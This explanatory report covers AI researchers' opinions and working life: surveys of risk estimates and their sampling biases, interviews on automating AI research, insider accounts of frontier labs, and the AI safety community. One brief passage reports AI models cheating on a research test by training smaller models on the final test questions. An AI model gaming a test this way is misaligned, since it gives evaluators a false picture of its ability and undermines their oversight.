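Several teams have asked AI researchers what they think of the systems they build, mostly by emailing questionnaires to thousands of paper authors and in one case through long interviews. Most replies came from universities, so opinion inside the frontier labs is harder to judge.

### What the large surveys found

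AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Among other things, they asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it in the 2023 survey, and that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean. Even so, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones.

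Forecasts of timing depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the questions are nearly equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

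Reports of a survey can also misstate what respondents were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, reported a 23 per cent probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had asked members what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best. It corrected the wording after readers complained.

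AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* follows the 2023 survey and covers the 2024 round. Its headline describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task had already come forward by 13 years.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* argues that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain they are. In their own survey, "Visions, values, voices", which ran in the summer of 2024, the team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse,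 misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

That result is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because someone who sees a one-in-20 chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team defined its categories. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment would bring the total to as much as 12 per cent, although merging malicious use with misuse would create a larger category, of about 20 per cent.

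Company and university researchers differed surprisingly little in the UCL survey. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, but they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent, against 4 per cent at universities). In industry 43 per cent wanted AI companies to get explicit permission from creators to use their work as training data, compared with 47 per cent in academia. Answers varied more with opinions about AGI. About half of all respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 per cent named hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1 and 10 per cent.

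Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a much sharper split, though again not between companies and universities. The survey's 111 respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
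| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Judging by the published percentages and averages, the survey included only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded it.

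Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the safety literature. For example, 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Worried people also have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed. Reading one passage is a weak test of Field's explanation, but the result does not support it.

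Two other surveys asked researchers whether AI systems are intelligent and whether they can have subjective experience. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 29 per cent of 303 researchers considered current language models intelligent, including about 56 per cent of students but only about 23 per cent of senior researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that there were AI systems able to feel or perceive anything from a first-person point of view. The median answer was a 1 per cent chance that one already existed in 2024, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. A sample of the American public gave similar forecasts, but 66 per cent of them supported regulating any such systems immediately,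 compared with 41 per cent of the researchers.

The most alarming answers came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous replies between rounds. On average, these experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of risk, if governments and companies took no extra precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

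A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than extinction. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, and they rated only the risks they knew best. They said governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for reducing these risks, and that users and the wider public were most vulnerable to them.

### Who answers, and who does not

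| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | About 15% | Authors at leading AI venues |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 7.6% | 77% universities and research organisations, 23% industry or government |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 | 6.2% | Authors at six leading conferences and journals |
| Field | 111 | About 10% | 66% academic, 16% industry, 9% safety |
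| Højer and colleagues | 303 | Unknown, because the link was open | 240 in academia, 59 in industry, some in both |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 20% of the 826 people whose replies the team could track | Specialists in AI risk from academia, industry, government and civil society |

Even these response rates slightly overstate participation. The UCL team's 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses it analysed came from 4.3 per cent of the people invited.

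A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Suppose a team surveys 100,000 researchers, 5 per cent of whom are very worried about extinction, and 20 per cent of the worried reply but only 7 per cent of the others. The team would receive 1,000 replies from worried researchers and 6,650 from the rest, so the worried would make up 13 per cent of the sample instead of 5. The overall response rate would be 7.65 per cent, almost exactly what the UCL team reported. Inviting ten times as many people would not reduce the bias, because the proportions would stay the same.

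A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Differences in seniority can also bias the results. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers. She suspects that junior people, who get less email, reply more often. This could matter a good deal, because the answers of students and senior researchers differed widely in the survey by Højer and colleagues.

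Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could look up, but they could not check whether people who did not answer held different opinions. Dreksler and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by paying $50 and leaving the topic, machine consciousness, out of the invitation. Interest in the topic therefore cannot explain who opened the survey, but more than nine in ten of the people who received the email still did not take part.

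Recruiting through networks and open invitations carries a greater risk of bias. Saeri and colleagues could track 163 of their 272 experts from invitation to completion. The others came through channels that included a public form on which people nominated themselves, and the researchers warn that such volunteers may be unusually concerned about AI. In an extreme case, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of between 40 and 60 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, far higher than the median in the AI Impacts survey. The event took place more than two years after that survey and the wording was slightly different, but who chose to attend probably explains much of the gap.

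The larger problem in comparing companies with universities is that "industry" covers anyone who works for a business, and most businesses that employ AI researchers do not train frontier models. Dreksler and colleagues recommend a separate survey of people who train them.

### Interviews about automated AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They covered automated AI research and whether it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace until the process no longer needs people. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two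 worked for non-profits.

The team found seven participants through their papers on the subject and eight through conference workshops on topics such as self-improving models. The other ten came through personal contacts, some made in a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field and colleagues asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which probably widened the range of views. But most participants must already have found the subject worth discussing, so the study cannot show how common any opinion is.

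Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said this was because automation would speed up every other risk, and in 17 they said it was because laws and institutions would fall behind. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, though 16 mentioned technical limits, such as a shortage of compute, that might prevent explosive growth.

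Most participants expected AI to become very good at programming, then take over parts of research projects, and eventually run whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and coming up with ideas worth testing, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments increasingly to keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. But in the main text, only ten of the 20 who answered clearly expected labs to keep such models in-house. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Even counting those six, the total is only 16. The abstract also lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, although it came up in only six interviews. Field alone developed the themes used to analyse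 the transcripts, and the team used the AI model Claude to classify each person's position, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

In 12 interviews, participants argued that releasing such a model would help competitors, and in ten, that chips used to serve customers cannot also run experiments. In favour of release, participants in ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue. A start-up founder said labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which is hard without a product to sell.

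Current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, though one expected change to be gradual. The academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles, but one professor saw none to automating a doctoral student's work. All the lab researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it, but one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. One group had seven people and the other had nine, so a few different recruits could have changed these results.

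### Why lab researchers and academics disagree

Lab researchers tended to attribute their views to what they had seen at work. A former employee recalled that colleagues had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, so they no longer trusted the arguments for the next one. The four former employees held mixed views, which is some evidence against this explanation, because people convinced by such experience should stay convinced after leaving. But four people are too few to settle the matter, and some may have left because they had doubts. Much of the evidence is also public. Several participants, including lab staff, based their forecasts on METR's published measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

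Labs may also attract people who already believe. Some lab participants said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the labs, and the surveys fit this account. Højer and colleagues found that researchers who aim to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current models intelligent. In the UCL survey, people who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Researchers like these have an obvious reason to apply to a frontier lab, but they could also have acquired their beliefs on the job. None of these surveys covered the same people before and after they moved, which would be a better test.

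Sceptics suggested that labs exaggerate because they answer to investors instead of reviewers. That is a good reason to discount a chief executive's public claims, but the interviews were anonymous, and staff had little to gain from calling their employer's plans a grave risk, though it might flatter them by implying that their technology is powerful. The UCL finding that company researchers worry more about hype also counts against the idea that companies make their staff uniformly optimistic.

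Universities have pressures of their own. One doctoral student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, because people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. If academics do hide their views, anonymous surveys should find more belief than public discussion does. The UCL survey is weak evidence of this. Half of its mostly academic sample agreed that AGI is inevitable, but the team did not define AGI, and respondents could have agreed even if they thought it was centuries away.

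Senior researchers' scepticism could come from the same academic culture, or from having watched earlier promises fail, as those about expert systems did in the 1980s.

Selection probably accounts for part of the divide, because it requires only that people prefer to work on things they believe in. It would also strengthen the other causes, because a lab that recruits believers and then shows them rapid progress will have few doubters. If selection does work this way, shared belief helps to explain what frontier labs pursue, but not the direction of AI research as a whole, because researchers outside the labs don't share it.

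### How the expectations compare with events

If lab researchers see more, their forecasts should be more accurate. One lab researcher assumed that the length of task AI can complete would keep doubling every four months. Tasks that take a person 40 hours were about five doublings away, so AI would be able to complete them in the spring of 2027. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is broadly in line with this forecast.

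AI has progressed faster in mathematics than many experts expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

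AI has done less well at coming up with research ideas. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that AI would probably find a significantly more efficient way to train models within a year or two. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. The participants who expected ideas to be harder than execution, both sceptics and optimists, have been right so far.

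Events have also supported the mixed answers about in-house models. The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came from a model it had not released, yet OpenAI and its rivals continue to sell very capable systems. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. It still needs people for some of this work, so the academics' doubts about an intelligence explosion remain untested.

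In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Being close to the work may have helped the leaders see how fast AI was improving, and their need to impress investors could explain why they overestimated it. But chief executives are not typical employees, and nobody has yet compared the accuracy of ordinary lab researchers and academics who forecast the same questions.

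## Fieldwork and insider accounts: daily work, status and motives inside the companies

Few outsiders have been able to watch people work in a frontier lab for long. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 for a profile in MIT Technology Review. The company disliked the result and did not speak to Hao again for three years. Most of the evidence therefore comes from former employees, writers with friends at the labs, and the companies themselves. Many of the writers' sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge how much these people know or what they stand to gain.

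### How the work is organised

One of the fullest first-hand accounts is *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), by Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who joined the company in May 2024, helped build its programming agent, Codex, and left about a year later. When he arrived, he asked for the next quarter's research plan and learned that there wasn't one, though OpenAI has since introduced one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the results looked good. Three or four versions of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. The head of the Codex team described each researcher as a "mini-executive". Researchers mostly worked on problems that intrigued them and tended to leave alone those that seemed boring or solved.

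Compute limits this freedom. Most ideas begin as small experiments, and somebody has to choose which of the promising ones go into a larger training run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 podcast interview that senior leaders divide the chips between research and products, the heads of research divide their share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips as projects finish. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the journalist Ashlee Vance in late 2025 that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects every month or two. OpenAI researchers can apparently start almost any project, but they need a few people's agreement to try it on a large scale.

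Leaders keep this decision for themselves because so much money is involved. French-Owen had co-founded Segment, a data company that handled a good part of the internet's traffic. One minor feature of Codex cost as much in GPUs as Segment's entire infrastructure. Safety teams compete for the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

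Product launches set the pace for many teams. In November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching a programming agent the following year, and by February it felt pressure to do so. About 17 people then built Codex in seven weeks. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights and worked most weekends. When the team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, two arrived the next day. Other groups at OpenAI worked at a steadier pace or looked after long training runs.

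According to French-Owen, people rose at OpenAI mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, and skill at presentations or office politics counted for less than at other companies. He also noticed that OpenAI had begun to hire more of its senior leaders from outside. Hao's 2020 profile described a formal job ladder with expectations for each level, which included both technical skill and commitment to the charter, the company's statement of mission. Junior staff had to absorb the charter, and the most senior staff had to hold others to it.

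Tijmen Blankevoort, a scientist who left Meta's AI group in 2025, described a very different workplace in an internal essay. He wrote that the group had a culture of fear, which he blamed on frequent performance reviews and layoffs, and he thought that few colleagues enjoyed the work or knew what the group's mission was. Both writers had decided to leave, but French-Owen left on good terms, thanked several executives and said he might return, so he had reason to be kind.

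Secrecy also limits what any one employee can report. French-Owen could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. OpenAI divided its internal messaging system into areas with different permissions and guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. Staff sometimes learned company news from the press. Several teams wrote their own software for the same job. French-Owen attributes this to their independence, but teams that cannot see one another's work will also duplicate it. He worked on products and saw little of the most secret research, so his remark that the best ideas "tend to win" is better evidence about Codex than about how OpenAI chooses its next big training run.

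### How AI is changing the job

The most detailed figures on how lab staff use AI come from Anthropic, which sells AI. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with its programming tool, Claude Code.

| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
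| Share of daily work that involves Claude (staff estimate) | 28% | 59% |
| Gain in productivity from Claude (staff estimate) | 20% | 50% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of use that adds new features to software | 14% | 37% |
| Share of use for design or planning | 1% | 10% |

The earlier figures are staff members' recollections of the previous year in the first two rows and records from February 2025 in the others.

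Although they used Claude heavily, more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were dull or easy to check, and kept most design decisions for themselves. The team that runs the first stage of training used Claude Code largely to build new features, often so that it could run extra experiments. AI therefore lets researchers test more ideas, which increases the competition for chips.

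Using Claude has also changed how some colleagues deal with one another, though about half of the people interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. One employee now takes 80 to 90 per cent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster. One person said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job", and some worried that they would lose the programming skills they need to check Claude's work.

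Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked employees for their opinions of the company's own product. The answers were not anonymous, since the first question asked for the respondent's name. About half of the respondents volunteered after seeing a message on an internal channel; of the employees whom the researchers contacted directly, only 31 per cent replied. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits or misremembered the previous year. The usage records avoid both problems, but they show only how the mix of tasks changed, not how much work people did.

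As a check, the company reports that the number of code changes each engineer completed per day rose by 67 per cent when it adopted Claude Code, but this count does not measure how much the changes matter. Staff estimated that 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. If Claude was involved in 59 per cent of all work, this new work made up about 16 per cent of the total. Some of it was small fixes and optional tools.

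METR (2026) tried to deal with this problem by asking about the value of people's work as well as its speed. Suppose an engineer used to do 40 hours of important work a week. With AI, the same work takes 30 hours, and the engineer spends the other ten making charts. The charts would have taken 50 hours by hand but are worth only as much as four hours of important work. The two gains are then:

- speed: (40 + 50) ÷ 40 = 2.25 times
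- value: (40 + 4) ÷ 40 = 1.1 times

An engineer who thinks about speed will honestly report that AI has more than doubled output, though the employer has gained only a tenth.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. In one version of the value question, respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

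Even the lower figures may be too high. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Anthropic replies that its staff avoid using Claude in the conditions that held those developers back, such as working on large bodies of code they already knew well. METR's own employees, who knew about the experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could see the work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

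METR's survey does not measure the frontier labs either. Academics and doctoral students made up 37 per cent of the sample, and only about 2 per cent of the people emailed took part. METR wants the labs to run a similar survey and to question managers too. The surveys Anthropic published with its models were smaller, with fewer than 20 people for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 130 for Mythos.

By July 2026, researchers at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul were also worried about losing their jobs to AI, according to The Information. Chen told the audience that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as OpenAI spends on hiring researchers. If so, OpenAI's output will depend more on compute and somewhat less on scarce people. Pachocki had earlier set a goal of building AI with the research skill of an intern by September 2026 and of a full researcher by March 2028.

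Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the conference that people would still have to come up with the ideas while AI ran the experiments. A test presented there partly supports this. AI models had to improve four smaller models by training them further. They succeeded, but less well than people would have, and mostly used conventional methods. Some cheated by training the smaller models on the final test questions. One of the test's creators nevertheless expected AI to match human researchers at this task by December.

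### Hope, inevitability and a stake in the future

The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at frontier labs why they do this work. Sun used to work in the technology industry, and some of the researchers were friends. The conversations were off the record and lasted about an hour each. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Sun recalled asking the researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old with average marks. Almost all had no idea, and most expected many people to lose their jobs within a few years. It was also fairly common for them to put the chance that AI would kill everyone at around 10 per cent.

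Insiders most often said they carried on because they hoped AI could end disease, make goods very cheap and free people from work they dislike. They thought these benefits would justify a painful transition. Many also believed that somebody would build the technology whatever they did. A worried researcher at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, Google and xAI would continue if Anthropic stopped, so it was better to stay and make the result safer. Some wanted a financial stake before their own labour lost its value.

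Labs offer a few researchers enormous sums because they think one person can make a difference, yet those researchers say the technology is inevitable and their leaving would change nothing. Both can be true if a researcher affects which lab builds the technology first but not when it arrives. In that case, inevitability is a reason to join a lab only if that lab's lead would make the outcome better. The belief also sustains itself, because if staff at every lab expect the others to continue, all of them will continue, including those who would prefer to slow down.

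The wish for a stake is tied to the idea of a "permanent underclass", which Sun explained to Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. If machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, workers will no longer be able to live on wages. Income will go to those who already own companies, chips or other capital, and anyone without wealth at that point will have no way to acquire it. Somebody who believes this should care more about owning shares in a lab than about a salary.

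Sun says the phrase is largely a joke and that most people in Silicon Valley don't literally believe it. Most economists and AI experts don't expect the extreme version either, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China* (Sun, 2026), which accompanied a *New York Times* essay based on more than 50 interviews. Even so, people in their twenties often told Sun that they were taking a job to escape the underclass. Independent writers and policy experts have also left their posts for the labs.

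A doctoral student at Berkeley told Sun that about half of the students in her year had decided to finish early and join AI labs, and that they had chosen dissertation topics to help them get hired. This is second-hand evidence about one group of students. If the practice is common, labs can influence what universities study without funding any of it, and this influence will not show up in counts of company grants.

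In private conversations, people may express views they would not express in public. Truex asked several questions about this, and Sun replied that many staff wanted somebody to write about the risks because their employers restricted what they could say. Sun's notes are good evidence that these motives exist, but they don't reliably show how common each one is because nobody else can check the conversations or count the answers.

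### Religion, magic and observed progress

Hao, who went on to write *Empire of AI* (2025), argues that belief in AGI works like a religion. Its followers expect a machine that will bring either paradise or ruin, and this makes almost any amount of money and power seem justified. OpenAI has also had something like rituals. In 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a company party. Hao describes the largest AI companies as "growing into modern-day empires" in an essay excerpted in a 2025 blog post, *Karen Hao: Silicon Valley has imperial ambitions!*

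The usual reply, which lab researchers gave Field and colleagues, is that they have watched the technology improve. Programming agents now do much of what junior engineers used to do, and some forecasts from lab researchers have held up well so far. Sun also thinks that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were sincere when they warned of mass job losses, because both toned down these warnings as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Sincere insiders can still be wrong, however, and Sun told Truex that many have only ever worked in software and assume that other jobs will be as easy to automate. Programmers have published huge amounts of code for AI to learn from, and a computer can quickly check whether a program runs. Few other jobs have both advantages. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle whether other jobs will be as easy to automate, because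 a computer can also check a proof.

The comparison with religion fits the chanting and the sense of mission better than it fits the forecasts, many of which have dates and can be proved wrong. It is also easy to apply too widely, since a researcher who expects AI to take over most programming may be extrapolating from last year's results without believing in a coming paradise.

Anthropologists have approached the same beliefs through the idea of magic. *Toward a phenomenology of mystification* (2026), an article in *Anthropological Theory* based on fieldwork, examines ambivalence about magic among technologists who build generative models. Engineers normally understand a machine because they designed it, but these models are so opaque that experimenting on them is often the only way to find out how they work.

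*The magic of AI* (2026), which introduces a collection of articles in the same journal, makes the bolder argument that AI's apparent autonomy is mostly a belief that people sustain together, and that this belief attracts investment, makes AI seem inevitable and hides the workers and infrastructure behind it. This plausibly explains the inevitability Sun heard about, since a lab can raise more money if investors think somebody is bound to succeed. The argument is less convincing about autonomy, because the average run of 21 actions without human input at Anthropic came from a count of what the software did, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

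Other critics see talk of magic as a way to avoid blame. The blog Making Science Public (2026) traces this criticism to Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford. In 2020 they coined "enchanted determinism", their term for the habit of treating deep learning as both impossible to explain and reliably accurate. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, describe how such claims can help developers escape legal or moral responsibility. This is a fair criticism of advertising, but an engineer who calls a model magical may only be admitting that nobody understands it.

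### Staff whose job is to raise concerns

Many technology companies employ people to look for bias, invasions of privacy and other harms in their AI products, work called responsible AI. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that awareness of these problems has grown, the work has become more routine and companies have adopted more guidelines and software tools for it. But the people doing it often lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools seldom suit the particular product they're working on.

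*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their colleagues organised work around launches and did not welcome concerns that might delay one. Companies set numerical goals, but avoided harms are hard to measure. Managers also reorganised teams often, and each time the ethics staff lost contacts who knew the product and trusted them. Without firm support from the company, individuals had to raise concerns at the risk of their own standing. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

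French-Owen describes similar conditions at OpenAI, with fast launches and teams that form and dissolve quickly, though he admired both. He also reports that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Sun found that technical safety research has considerable status among AI researchers, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton support it, and that companies value it because badly behaved models are hard to sell. Staff who ask whether a product should be launched at all cannot make that commercial argument.

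Most research on responsible AI concerns the technology industry in general, so it may not describe frontier labs well. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. About 80 per cent included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which probably helps them understand the subject, but they are also reviewing research on their own industry.

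In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier disasters to suggest how technology companies could become safer. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that cold weather could damage its seals, but the organisation did not act on their warning. Kroll and colleagues see the same hazards in the technology industry, including constant rush and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. They recommend giving safety staff senior posts and rewarding "curmudgeons" who keep looking for faults. Their argument rests on accidents in other industries, and they did not observe an AI lab at work. The seven-week sprint that produced Codex is the kind of rush they warn about, but French-Owen's account contains no evidence that it made Codex less safe.

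## Studies of the AI safety community: its funders, training routes and critics

Many safety researchers at frontier labs come from a community that was worrying about dangerous AI before most of those labs existed. It grew out of two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism. Effective altruists try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Rationalists, who gathered on web forums such as LessWrong, want to reason better. Many rationalists feared early on that an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. Effective altruists took up this concern partly because many of them give great weight to the interests of future generations, a view called longtermism.

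### From reading group to lab

Members of the AI safety community use the term "field-building", which the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community. A student might join a university reading group, follow the debates on LessWrong, take an online course and ask 80,000 Hours for career advice. The next step is often a fellowship. MATS, in Berkeley, pairs each participant with a mentor for about three months. The mentor may work at a frontier lab, and the resulting research helps participants apply for jobs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, offers a funded summer fellowship to scholars in economics, law and related fields, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. People who complete such programmes go to labs, non-profits and government institutes.

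*Field Building Analysis*, an online summary of other people's estimates, puts the AI safety field at 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. A version of the same article, Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field Building Analysis*, gives a figure of 400 for 2022 and growth rates of 21 to 30 per cent a year. Even at 30 per cent a year, 400 people would have grown to only about 880 by 2025. The later count may have been more thorough. The figure of 1,100 is about a fifth of Anthropic's present staff.

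The same summary reports that 37 per cent of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, which runs online courses, went on to work full-time in AI safety. It estimates that each career change cost $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme, with MATS among the more intensive. Some of these people would have changed careers anyway. If half would have, each additional safety worker cost twice as much. Labs that hire these workers still save money, because donors paid for the training.

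Philanthropists gave AI safety $110–130 million in 2024, less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in three days in the first half of 2026. The largest funder has long been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2017 it granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that advises American officials on technology and security. Both grants gave people from a small community access to decision-makers, though neither was large by the standards of today's labs.

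Anthropic's employees could soon give far more. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that they hold $232 billion in shares. One per cent of that would be roughly 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic may prefer technical research to campaigns against the company.

### How the community's ideas spread

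In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy analysed four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities link moral convictions to claims about knowledge, and that members then take the resulting ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

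The activities can reinforce one another. A forecast that AGI is close makes the danger seem urgent, which attracts donors who pay for research and prizes. Students who read the results on a forum may then ask a career adviser how to help. Ahmed later argued, in *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American fear that China will build AGI first.

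Prizes are a less obvious source of influence. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about AI. The fund chose the question, even though the contest rewarded disagreement. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still thriving afterwards, so it did not depend on a single donor.

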